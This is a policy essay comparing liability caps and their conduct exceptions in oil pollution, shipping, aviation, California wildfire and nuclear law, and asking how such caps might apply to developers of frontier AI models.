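Tanker owners and polluters under Superfund can both lose their liability caps if their misconduct is serious enough. How often a cap with this kind of exception holds depends on how serious the fault must be, whose fault counts and who has to prove it.

### Degrees of fault

Lawyers rank fault roughly as follows. The examples concern a developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon.

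| Degree of fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care | The developer tests the model but leaves out some questions it should have asked |
| Gross negligence | An extreme departure from reasonable care | The developer releases the model without testing it for this danger at all |
| Recklessness | Going ahead despite knowing facts that reveal a serious danger | The developer sees the model fail the test and releases it anyway |
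| Intent | Wanting the harm, or being practically certain that it will follow | The developer gives the model to terrorists to help them attack |

The person claiming damages normally has to prove fault, whatever its degree. Recklessness and intent are harder to prove than negligence because they depend on what people at the company knew, and most of the evidence of that is in the company's files.

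A cap applies less often when a lower degree of fault is enough to remove it. If only intent removes it, the cap will apply after nearly every accident, since companies rarely cause disasters on purpose. Only careful companies keep a cap that ordinary negligence removes. Such a cap would be pointless where liability itself requires negligence, as it mostly does for AI in the United States, because a careful developer would owe nothing anyway.

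The same shortcut can also be a worse fault when more is at stake. In 1822, Supreme Court justice Joseph Story gave the example of a bag left unguarded in the street for a short time. Leaving a bag of apples there is ordinary neglect, but leaving a bag of jewels is gross negligence. By the same reasoning, skipping a test might be ordinary negligence for a photo-editing app and gross negligence for a frontier model.

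### The Oil Pollution Act

The Oil Pollution Act, passed in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of the previous year, makes the responsible company strictly liable for clean-up costs and damages, up to a general cap. For an offshore well, the U.S. Code sets the cap at $75 million plus all clean-up costs, so it limits only liability for other losses, such as fishermen's lost income and harm to wildlife. The government must adjust the figure for inflation and had raised it to about $168 million by 2023.

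A company loses the cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or by breaking a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. The conduct of its employees and contractors counts as its own. It also loses the cap if it fails to report a spill it knows about, refuses to help with the clean-up, or disobeys a clean-up order without good reason. An AI statute could copy these last three conditions, because a developer that conceals the theft of a dangerous model gives potential victims less time to protect themselves.

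Breach of a regulation is usually much easier to prove than gross negligence, but whether it lifts the cap depends on how regulators word their rules. In 2010, one rule required oil companies to case and cement their wells so as to prevent fluids from escaping into the sea. A federal court refused in 2012 to lift the cap for breach of this rule, reasoning that the rule amounted to a ban on oil spills, but it took the opposite view in 2014. On the later view, the cap offers little protection to a company whose cement fails and lets oil escape, even if the company was careful.

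AI regulators could cause the same problem. If a regulation required developers to prevent catastrophic harm, almost any catastrophe would put the developer in breach, and the cap would rarely apply. A regulation that required specific tests before release would remove the cap only if a developer skipped them and the omission contributed to the harm.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well and exploded on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days and released more than 200 million gallons of oil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*.

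BP (2010) waived the Oil Pollution Act's $75 million cap in a court filing that October, while denying gross negligence, and urged the other companies responsible for the well and rig to do the same. BP probably gave up less than it seemed to, because a court might have lifted the cap anyway and the act leaves victims free to bring claims under state law.

*Gross Negligence under the US Clean Water Act and General Maritime Law* (Van Hende and Wawryk, 2014) reports that by June 2014 BP had paid individuals and businesses about $11 billion, nearly 150 times the cap. BP's early estimate of its total costs, including clean-up and penalties, was about $41 billion, which it later raised to about $65 billion.

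The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) ruled in September that BP had been grossly negligent and reckless. Since BP had waived the cap, the ruling mainly affected civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, raising the maximum to $4,300 a barrel, about four times the ordinary amount. But the court gave gross negligence the same meaning in that act as in the Oil Pollution Act, which sets the cap, so similar evidence would have decided a dispute over the cap. If BP had insisted on the cap, some victims might have waited more than four years to learn whether it applied.

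The central evidence was a safety test that BP misread. Before removing the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil and gas, the crew lowered the pressure in the well and watched whether it rose again. Any rise meant the well was not sealed. The pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch, but BP's manager on the rig declared the test a success, though he later told investigators that the results had looked "squirrely".

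About an hour after the test, a senior BP engineer in Houston told the manager that the test could not count as a success with those readings. They still had about 36 minutes to stop the work before the oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer, the safety valve on the seabed. Neither ordered a new test. The court found this reckless because the danger was great, the test was simple to interpret, and repeating it would have cost very little compared with a blowout.

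The court held, as an alternative ground, that a series of negligent decisions together amounted to gross negligence. BP had skipped a cement check that its own guidance called for, although the specialists and equipment were already on the rig. The judge concluded that BP had mainly wanted to save time and money.

BP responded that gross negligence is "a very high bar" and that the evidence had not met it, according to ABA Journal's *BP grossly negligent in Gulf oil spill, federal judge rules*. It had argued that the term requires actual awareness of the risk. The court disagreed, but it also found BP reckless, so BP was grossly negligent under either definition. Van Hende and Wawryk note that the case therefore gives little guidance on conduct that is grossly negligent but not reckless, which many AI disputes might involve.

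### Two tests for shipowners

The drilling contractor Transocean, which operated the rig, did try to limit its liability. It relied on an American law of 1851 that lets a shipowner pay no more than the ship's value after the accident plus any freight it is due. Transocean put this at $26.7 million. (The law does not limit claims under the Oil Pollution Act.)

The owner loses this cap if the negligence was within its "privity or knowledge", meaning that its managers knew or should have known about the problem. Claimants must first prove negligence, and the owner must then prove that its managers neither knew nor should have known about it. Transocean could not prove this because it knew that its crews lacked training in diverting escaping gas overboard. It also had not changed a battery in the blowout preventer since 2007, although its own policy called for a new one every year.

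The Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, which sets the general cap for ships in most other countries, protects owners far more reliably. To remove the cap, claimants must prove that the owner personally caused the loss and either intended it or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". A captain's recklessness does not count against the company unless its senior managers share in it. The American court found Transocean negligent but not reckless, so the company would probably have kept its cap under this test.

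The test for lifting a cap is very hard, but not impossible, to meet. English courts first lifted a cap under the convention in 2016, after a judge found that the owner of the cargo ship *Atlantik Confidence* had arranged for its crew to sink it. The same year, Spain's Supreme Court lifted the cap of the *Prestige*'s owner under a similar test in the tanker treaty.

Governments agreed to this test in 1976 in exchange for higher limits. This makes some sense because an insurer can offer more cover for a given premium if it knows that the cap will almost always hold. The American law does the reverse. Its limit can be close to zero for a sunken ship but is much easier to break. Victims of an AI accident might prefer a $10 billion cap that almost always holds to a $100 million cap that is easier to break, especially if proving misconduct would take years.

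### Airlines have to prove they were careful

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 set a low cap on what airlines owed for passengers injured or killed on international flights. As Moore explains in *An End to the Warsaw Convention*, passengers could recover more only if they proved wilful misconduct, until the Montreal Convention of 1999 ended that rule.

The Montreal Convention divides each passenger's claim into two tiers. The airline is strictly liable for the first 151,880 SDR, according to the law firm Motley Rice, or about $219,000 at the mid-2026 exchange rate. Above that amount, its liability is unlimited unless it proves that it was not negligent, or that someone else was solely to blame. (The treaty still caps claims for delays and luggage.)

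Suppose a passenger's death causes a loss of 1 million SDR. The airline owes the family 151,880 SDR even if it was careful, and the other 848,120 SDR unless it can show that it was careful. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the airline pays the full loss, whereas unclear evidence under the Oil Pollution Act usually leaves the cap in place.

This allocation of the burden would suit AI well, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Suppose an AI system kills 150 people, each death is worth $10 million in damages, and the first tier is $250,000 per victim. The developer would pay $37.5 million in any case, and a total of $1.5 billion if it could not prove that it had been careful. If a terrorist had used the model and was solely at fault, the developer would owe only the first tier. A developer whose careless safeguards had made the attack possible could not use that defence.

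The number of seats on a plane limits what an airline can owe its passengers, but an AI accident has no such limit. A pandemic that killed 1 million people would cost even a careful developer $250 billion under the first tier. A legislature that adopted the two tiers for AI would probably also need to cap what careful developers pay per event.

### California's wildfire fund

California courts can hold a power company liable for property damage from fires its equipment starts, even if the company was careful. This liability helped push the state's largest utility, PG&E, into bankruptcy in 2019. The legislature responded that year by creating a $21 billion fund, which the shareholders and customers of the three big utilities pay for.

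After a fire, the utility and its insurers pay the first $1 billion or so of claims, and the fund covers the rest. The state's utility regulator then reviews the company's conduct. If the company acted imprudently, it must repay the fund, up to a cap of 20% of its equity in its power lines and related equipment. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 254*, the company loses that cap if it commits wilful misconduct or has no valid safety certificate. The cap limits only what the company owes the fund, so victims do not bear the loss above it as long as the fund has money.

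To get the annual certificate, a utility needs, among other things, an approved plan for preventing fires. The certificate also means that, in the regulator's review, the utility has to prove it acted prudently only if someone raises a serious doubt.

San Diego Gas & Electric estimates its cap at about $1.4 billion. Suppose one of its fires causes $10 billion of damage, the fund pays $9 billion, and the regulator decides that the company was imprudent and should bear the whole loss. The company repays $1.4 billion if it has a certificate and the full $9 billion if it doesn't. The certificate saves the company $7.6 billion, which gives it a strong reason to meet the certificate's conditions but little reason to do more.

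The Eaton fire of January 2025 tested the fund. It killed 19 people near Los Angeles during a drought, in winds of up to 100 miles per hour. S&P Global reports that the fire has been linked to idle transmission equipment. The local utility, Southern California Edison, held a valid certificate when the fire began. Edison will keep its cap if the regulator finds that it was imprudent but did not commit wilful misconduct.

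Claims from this one fire were soon draining the fund, according to Kuang's *Add $18 billion to California wildfire recovery fund*. In September 2025, the legislature passed SB 254, which created a second account of up to $18 billion. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that customers and shareholders would each contribute half. The shareholders' half is $5.1 billion in fixed payments from 2029 to 2045 and $3.9 billion due only if the account needs it, according to *California enacts wildfire fund extension with up to $18 billion*. The new account covers only fires after the law took effect, so it adds no money for victims of the Eaton fire.

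The legislature kept both the cap and the certificate. But it required the utilities to invest $6 billion in fire prevention, such as burying power lines, without earning a profit on it, according to CalChamber's *Governor Signs Bill Strengthening State Wildfire Fund* (2025). This requirement may do more for safety than a stricter conduct exception would have, because the utilities have to spend the money before there is a fire.

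### What would show that an AI developer was reckless

Courts have few precedents on careless AI development, let alone reckless development. The BP ruling suggests what they might look for.

A failed safety test would be strong evidence of misconduct, especially if the developer released the model without fixing the problem or repeating the test. But AI tests seldom produce results as clear as the pressure reading on BP's rig. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, experts may disagree about whether it has passed. A statute could require developers to set the pass mark before they run a test and treat an inconclusive result as a failure, as the court did with the test of BP's well.

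Warnings from staff would also matter. The BP engineer's call was damaging because he was an expert, he raised a specific problem, and his colleague still had time to act. A safety researcher's message that a model's safeguards do not work would be similar evidence. A chief executive's public statement that AI might kill everyone would be much weaker evidence, because it is not about the specific release.

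Such a warning might never reach senior managers. That would make no difference under the Oil Pollution Act, where employees' misconduct counts as the company's, but it could let the developer keep its cap under the shipping test. If an AI system had reviewed the test results and no employee had read them, the developer might argue that nobody knew of the danger. A statute could prevent this by treating the developer as knowing whatever a careful company would have found in its own records.

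A developer's breach of its own safety policy would be evidence of recklessness but should not be conclusive proof, since some policies require more than reasonable care. If every breach removed the cap, developers would write vaguer policies. The Illinois General Assembly bill would allow a vague policy, because it requires only an "illustrative summary" of what the developer may do when a model reaches a risk threshold. A developer could then release a model that had reached the threshold without breaching its policy, so the law would have to set a minimum standard for the policy.

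Developers might also avoid tests that could later be used against them. The definition of recklessness in the BP case reduces this problem because it covers people who knew the facts or had reason to know them. BP's failure to check the cement also counted against the company. A statute could go further and presume that a developer that skipped a standard test would have failed it.

The definition of recklessness matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a developer's own review finds a 5% chance that a model will cause mass deaths, and the developer releases it anyway. A court using the definition in the BP case would probably call this reckless, because the danger is plain and far greater than negligence requires. Under the shipping test, the victims would have to prove that the developer knew mass deaths would probably result. A 5% chance is not probable, so the developer would keep its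 cap. An AI statute should not copy the shipping test's wording if its conduct exception is meant to apply to catastrophes.

### How likely the finding has to be

A conduct exception makes developers more careful only if they expect courts to apply it. Take the earlier developer with $80 billion in assets, which is strictly liable up to a $5 billion cap. A $60 million precaution would halve its 0.2% yearly risk of a $100 billion accident. Let q be the chance that, after an accident, a court would lift the cap because the developer had not taken the precaution. The developer's expected yearly costs would be:

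- with the precaution: $60 million + 0.1% × $5 billion = $65 million
- without it: 0.2% × ($5 billion + q × $75 billion) = $10 million + q × $150 million

The developer saves money by taking the precaution only if q is above about 37%. An exception for gross negligence might put q above that level if the precaution is well known and obviously needed, but an exception that requires proof of intent almost certainly would not.

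The developer described earlier, with only $20 billion in assets, would skip the precaution even if a court were certain to lift the cap, because it has too little to lose.

### Whether a safety report should earn protection

Some legislators would go beyond conduct exceptions and let developers earn a cap or shield by publishing safety documents. The main objection is that this rewards paperwork. The court that found BP reckless also found that it had a safety management system covering the rig, and that the evidence did not show the system to be defective. Van Hende and Wawryk criticise the court for giving the system only three paragraphs, since other investigators had blamed BP's safety management. But the finding shows why good documents are a poor basis for immunity, since BP's staff went ahead after a failed test despite the system.

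Supporters of conditional protection can reply that the law could instead require outside audits of what a developer does. The auditors could check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, acted on the results and investigated warnings from staff. A developer that misled its auditors would lose its protection. This would be a large improvement on SB 3444, under which a developer explains whether it uses outside assessors but does not have to use them.

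Audits would not catch everything. BP made its worst mistake in a single evening, and an AI developer could also make a bad decision in the last hours before a release, after the auditors had left. Developers usually pay their auditors, which may discourage harsh findings. Edison's certificate came from a state agency rather than a firm it had hired, but it did not prevent the Eaton fire.

An audit would therefore be a better reason for partial protection than for a full liability shield. For example, a developer might normally have to prove that it was careful, as an airline does, but if it had been audited, the victims would have to prove that it was careless. Victims would still have a claim if they could find the evidence, and the developer would still have a reason to be careful after the audit.

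Publication alone is a weaker reason for protection, since legislatures can require it, as California, New York and Illinois have done. The best argument for protecting developers who publish is that they will publish less if lawyers can use every admission against them. A narrower rule could address that concern by stopping victims from using the published report as evidence of fault, while still letting them obtain the underlying test results and messages. American courts similarly do not generally let victims use safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

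## Nuclear power: capped and uncapped liability compared

The American cap on liability for nuclear accidents has no exception for the operator's conduct, so even a reckless operator keeps it. After an accident at one reactor, the whole industry would owe at most about $16.3 billion. Japan, Germany and Switzerland set no general limit on what an operator owes, and Japan has had to apply its law to a catastrophe. Because a reactor can do more damage than any power company could pay for, these laws offer the closest comparison between capped and uncapped liability for catastrophes.

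### The American system, step by step

In the 1950s, the US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but the companies and their suppliers feared ruinous claims, and insurers would provide only $60 million of cover. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress promised another $500 million of federal cover and capped liability at the total, $560 million. A government study that year estimated that a very bad accident could do $7 billion of property damage, more than 12 times the cap.

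Congress later moved the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Amendments in 1975 made operators share the cost of each other's accidents and reduced the federal promise to pay as more industry money became available. That promise effectively ended for large reactors in November 1982, when the 80th one received its licence, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

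NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Step | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Site insurance | The operator's insurer | $500 million | $500 million |
| 2. Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15.5 billion |
| 3. Surcharge of 5%, if claims may exceed that total | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor | About $16.3 billion |
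| 4. Anything above | Congress decides | No fixed amount | No fixed total |

This is a general cap because it covers nuclear accidents of any size, but it is so high that it would reduce claims only after a catastrophe.

Each site must carry $500 million of insurance, however many reactors it has. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this insurance in 2025, or 0.3% of the coverage. The only seller is a pool of insurance companies. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a limit for the lifetime of the site, not for each accident.

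If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute, even if it had nothing to do with the accident. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so it would take more than six years to collect the full amount. A federal court must also approve a plan for dividing the money before more than 15% of the total can be paid out.

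The cap depends on the number of reactors in the scheme and the number of accidents. When a reactor leaves, the industry's maximum liability falls by about $166 million, although the other reactors are as dangerous as before. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one site released radiation together, the cap would be $47.8 billion.

Above the limit, victims depend on Congress for compensation. In 1975 it committed itself to protecting the public if an accident's damage exceeded the limit, and in 1988 it set a goal of "full and prompt compensation", but the act does not specify a source of money. The Supreme Court relied partly on the 1975 commitment when it upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). A cap for AI that gave victims nothing in exchange might be easier to challenge.

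No American accident has yet gone beyond the first step, so nobody knows how well the later steps would work. The most expensive accident, at Three Mile Island, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

Small reactors have a much lower liability limit. For a reactor below 100 megawatts, the operator needs at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers further damage up to the original limit of $560 million, which has lost more than 90% of its value to inflation since 1957. One planned power plant would cover six 77-megawatt reactors with a single $74 million policy. A cap for AI could have the same flaw if its requirements depended on the size of each model, because a developer might run many models just below the threshold.

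Congress originally gave the scheme ten years, to help a new industry get started. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports that the regulator recommended extending it for only ten more years, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new types of reactor. Congress extended it for 40 years, until the end of 2065. If legislators give the AI industry a temporary cap, the industry will probably ask for a similar extension.

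### Who pays and who has a reason to be careful

American victims can sue anyone they think is responsible, including the maker of a faulty pump. But the operator's insurance and the industry payments cover whoever turns out to be liable, so the pump maker pays nothing. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, calls this the "omnibus" feature and argues that it makes claims easier to settle. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context* calls this arrangement economic channelling. Under legal channelling, which most other countries use, victims can sue only the operator.

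If the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the operator can no longer argue that it took reasonable care, that the victim was partly to blame, or that a natural disaster or another person's act caused the harm. It also cannot use a short filing deadline to block a suit brought within three years of the victim discovering the injury and its cause. The act bars punitive damages in at least some cases, though Arceneaux and colleagues say it is unclear how far the ban extends. Weil's proposal to charge AI developers for near misses through punitive damages could not work under a similar ban.

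The scheme is much better at raising money than at making the operator at fault pay. Suppose a company owns one reactor, which has an accident that does $16.3 billion of damage. The insurer pays the first $500 million, and the company then pays about $166 million, the same as the owner of every other reactor. The company therefore bears about 1% of the harm. A precaution that reduced the yearly probability of this accident by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1.6 million a year to society, but it would save the company less than $17,000 a year in expected payments.

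Operators have reasons besides liability to be careful. The regulator can shut down an unsafe plant, and an accident can destroy one worth billions of dollars. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers spent on claims by the public. Even with a liability cap of zero, the owner would have had good reason to prevent the accident.

Operators also have a reason to watch each other, since each could be billed for another's accident. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and shares advice. Trout describes a case in which a utility didn't act on the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. That financial risk is probably only part of why operators cooperated, since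 they also knew that a second accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

### Europe's three tiers

Much of western Europe follows the Paris Convention of 1960 and a supplementary treaty signed in Brussels. Member countries agreed to raise the amounts in 2004, but the changes took effect only in 2022. Tran gives the tiers as €700 million, €500 million and €300 million:

| Tier | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
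|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator, through insurance or other financial security | At least €700 million | €700 million |
| 2 | The country where the plant is | €500 million | €1.2 billion |
| 3 | All members of the Brussels treaty | €300 million | €1.5 billion |

Taxpayers provide more than half of the European total, whereas the American nuclear industry pays the full $16.3 billion itself. The European total is about a tenth as large.

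Under the Paris Convention, a country must normally make the operator of a power reactor liable for at least €700 million. France caps its operators' liability at that amount, but other members can set a higher cap or none. Liability is strict, and victims can sue only the operator. Operators are liable for damage caused by terrorism and, since the 2004 revision, by exceptional natural disasters, but not for damage caused by war. People generally have 30 years to claim for injuries and ten for property damage.

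The revised treaties also cover the reasonable cost of restoring a significantly damaged environment. If fallout contaminated a lake, the public authority could claim the cost of removing the sediment, and a fishing business could claim its lost income. Like the tanker treaties, these treaties do not assign a monetary value to nature itself.

Adding environmental claims to a capped scheme can leave less money for people. Suppose a nuclear accident causes €1 billion of injuries and property damage, and restoring the land and water would cost another €2 billion. If €1.5 billion were available for compensation, it would cover the injuries and property damage in full. But if the environmental claims had to be paid from the same money, each claimant would receive only half of what they were owed, unless national law gave injuries priority. The EU's Environmental Liability Directive has no cap,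 but it would not cover the shortfall because it excludes nuclear accidents. A legislature that extends an AI cap to ecological harm should therefore raise the cap or set a separate limit for that harm.

### Operators without a cap

Three countries are the best-known examples of unlimited liability:

| Country | Legal limit on the operator's liability | Financial security for a large power plant |
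|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | ¥120 billion |
| Germany | None, except €2.5 billion for damage from war and similar events | €2.5 billion |
| Switzerland | None | €1.2 billion |

(Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023.)

Under uncapped liability, victims can claim everything the operator owns, but only the financial security is guaranteed. After an accident that did $10 billion of damage, American victims could expect full payment within a few years. Swiss victims would have €1.2 billion in financial security and a claim against a company that had just lost its main source of income. Two of the Swiss plants belong to separate companies set up by groups of utilities, so even a rich shareholder might not have to cover the shortfall.

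Germany dealt with this problem better. Its operators insured only the first €256 million or so, and their parent companies agreed to provide the rest of the €2.5 billion between them. This gave victims access to money from outside the company that ran the plant, without the government having to pay.

### What unlimited liability delivered after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), then Japan's largest utility.

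TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but it could still have owed victims nothing, because Japanese law excuses an operator if the cause is "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". The government said this exemption did not apply, since an operator in Japan should expect earthquakes and tsunamis.

The ¥120 billion of financial security came from the state, which covered earthquakes because private insurers would not. TEPCO had about ¥2.5 trillion in net assets a year before the accident. By the early 2020s, it had paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, including much of the cost of decontaminating land. That was over 80 times the financial security and four times the company's net assets before the accident.

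Nearly all the money for TEPCO's compensation payments came through a public body that the government created in 2011. The government gives this body bonds, which the body cashes to fund TEPCO. By the end of 2023, the government had decided to raise the limit on these bonds to ¥15.4 trillion. It also took majority control of TEPCO in 2012 in return for ¥1 trillion of new capital.

TEPCO and the other nuclear operators are supposed to repay the bonds over several decades. In the early years of the scheme, they contributed about ¥163 billion a year. TEPCO paid around a third of this, and it also pays extra when it makes a profit. At that rate, the regular contributions alone would take about 60 years to repay ¥10 trillion. The other operators had not caused the accident or agreed in advance to share its cost, but they could recover much of their contribution through electricity prices. Since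 2020, part of the cost has also been included in the network charges that nearly all Japanese electricity customers pay.

Estimates of the total damage differ widely. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while Arceneaux and colleagues put it above $200 billion. The larger figure appears to include clean-up costs. In 2023, Japan's government estimated that compensation, decontamination, waste storage and dismantling the reactors would together cost ¥23.4 trillion.

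Victims probably did better than they would have if TEPCO had gone bankrupt, because the holders of its bonds, worth several trillion yen, had a legal right to be paid before ordinary creditors such as evacuees. Instead, TEPCO kept operating and paid standard sums under official guidelines, such as ¥100,000 a month to each person who had to leave home, as compensation for distress. But the rescue also spared bondholders any loss and left shareholders with part of their investment.

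Under the American limit for three reactors, the industry would have paid $47.8 billion, about half of the $90 billion. The US government would then have had to decide, as Japan's did, whether to cover the rest, but it would have had no legal claim against the operator for that amount. In Japan, the money was available because the government decided to provide it, and unlimited liability mainly determined who would repay the state.

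Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough either. In 2008, the company's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, well above the ground the reactors stood on. Managers asked for more research instead of ordering defences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japanese nuclear governance before the accident.

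In the standard economic model, TEPCO would have ignored most of the harm, because its assets were only about a quarter of the compensation it later paid. Its managers might also have expected the state to rescue the company. But one accident cannot show how careful TEPCO would have been with a cap, or how many accidents unlimited liability prevented at other plants. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion for failing to prevent the accident, but an appeal court overturned the ruling in 2025. No executive could have paid that much, though the threat of losing everything they owned might influence managers more than a claim against their employer.

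### How large the American subsidy is

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not have to insure against damage above it. Three well-known estimates of its value are far apart:

| Estimate | Yearly subsidy per reactor |
|---|---|
| Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell, 1990 | About $60 million before 1982; about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988 |
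| Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes, 1998 | About $2.3 million after 1988 |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $600,000 |

Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy from the liability cap by using operators' private insurance premiums to calculate what it would cost to insure the full damage. Heyes and Liston-Heyes used the same basic method but corrected the calculation, which reduced the estimate by about nine-tenths. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor and warned that the figure was very uncertain. By then, the amount the industry would have to pay per accident had grown to about $10 billion, so less of the possible damage was above the cap.

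The main difficulty is that the premium for the first few hundred million dollars of cover says little about accidents that cost hundreds of times as much. The expected harm above the cap is the probability of such an accident multiplied by the damage that the cap excludes. With today's cap of $16.3 billion, different assumptions give very different results:

| Yearly probability per reactor | Damage | Expected harm above the cap, per reactor per year |
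|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $84,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $840,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200 billion | $18.4 million |

The last row is close to the world's accident record so far. Reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and two accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, caused far more than $16.3 billion of damage. American regulators can fairly object that the Chernobyl reactor had a dangerous design and no strong containment building. Two accidents are also too few for a reliable estimate.

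These figures also exaggerate what the cap saves operators, since bankruptcy already limits what a power company can lose. If the company had only $5 billion in assets, its victims could recover more under the American scheme, which gives them $16.3 billion, than from an unlimited claim against the company and its insurer.

Nobody could confidently fill in even this small table for AI. A legislature that capped developers' liability below the damage a catastrophe could cause would be granting a subsidy of unknown size.

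### How well the analogy fits AI

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, called in November 2025 for governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance. Trout based his proposal for strict, exclusive and capped liability on the nuclear scheme, which he calls a success. The AI and nuclear industries both have few operators and could have rare, very large accidents.

The history of nuclear insurance supports Trout on one important point, because insurers started without a record of losses. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the insurers' other obstacles included very large possible losses and few customers to spread them across. Insurers pooled their money and have provided cover ever since. But the $60 million they offered in 1957 is worth only about $700 million today, and the federal promise had to remain in place for large reactors for another 25 years. AI also has fewer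 companies to share the bill. If ten developers each owed as much as the owner of one reactor, they would raise only about $1.6 billion.

Trout gives another reason for compulsory insurance that doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison. He expects the most successful AI developers to be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance would make them pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than their own.

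Kierans and colleagues studied four industries and consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI. They acknowledge Kapoor's objection that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events, while AI does not. They reply that they are comparing AI with power stations, not weapons. This answers only part of the objection, because a power station also has one operator, a fenced site and a limited amount of fuel.

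That physical control makes licensing and inspection much easier. An American company needs a licence to run a commercial reactor, and the NRC and the insurers both inspect the site, but it needs no federal licence to train a frontier model. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a liability cap could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, as they believe the Price-Anderson Act did for reactor operators. But those operators had to meet the NRC's standards regardless of the cap. If Congress capped AI developers' liability without regulating them in a similar way, it would copy only half of the nuclear arrangement.

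Channelling is also harder when a developer releases its model's weights. Suppose a start-up downloads a model, removes its safeguards and sells it to criminals. If only the original developer is liable, the start-up has no reason to be careful, but if only the start-up is liable, victims may recover almost nothing. Tran doubts that legislators could find the right company to hold liable in such a fragmented industry. The American form of channelling might help, because victims could sue either company and the developer's insurance would pay. The law could then let the insurer recover the money from a start-up that had deliberately removed the safeguards, a conduct exception that would apply only to the start-up.

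The American nuclear liability scheme covers accidents that result from theft or sabotage, and Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers should similarly remain responsible for misuse. But a saboteur has to get past guards to reach a reactor, while someone who wants help with a weapon can simply open a chatbot. A developer would be liable for the behaviour of hundreds of millions of users, whom it cannot search as a nuclear plant searches people at its gate. The same rule would therefore be much more expensive for AI developers, although it would also give them a strong reason to improve their safeguards and monitoring.

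Causation would also be harder to prove for AI than for nuclear accidents. After Fukushima, many people qualified for payment because they had lived in an evacuation zone. If several companies' AI agents together caused a blackout, the victims' locations would not show which developer should pay, though a shared fund could compensate the victims before anyone had settled the developers' shares.

The biggest difference for safety may be that a meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor, while a model that helps cause a pandemic still works afterwards. The developer could keep selling it unless customers, regulators or a court intervened. The good safety record of American reactors under a cap is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would be equally careful under one.

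AI accidents could also cross borders more easily than radiation. Under the nuclear treaties, claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. But Tran notes that the Paris and Vienna Conventions operated independently until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country under one treaty did not automatically create liability for damage in a country under the other. China, which has many reactors, belongs to neither. If an American model attacked companies in 50 countries on the same day, each country's courts could apply a different cap, or none.

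## Who pays beyond the developer: insurers, pools and the state

A nuclear operator can buy $500 million of liability insurance for one site. AI developers can find much less, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy that covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that such cover doesn't exist.

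### What developers and operators can buy

Developers also hold ordinary business insurance, such as general liability and cyber policies, but a large claim can exhaust it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the same filing, made in October ahead of its initial public offering, Anthropic warned that "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Nobody in the market seems to be offering the cover that Anthropic and Lewin-Smith say is missing, although companies list many unlikely risks in these filings and Lewin-Smith has insurance to sell.

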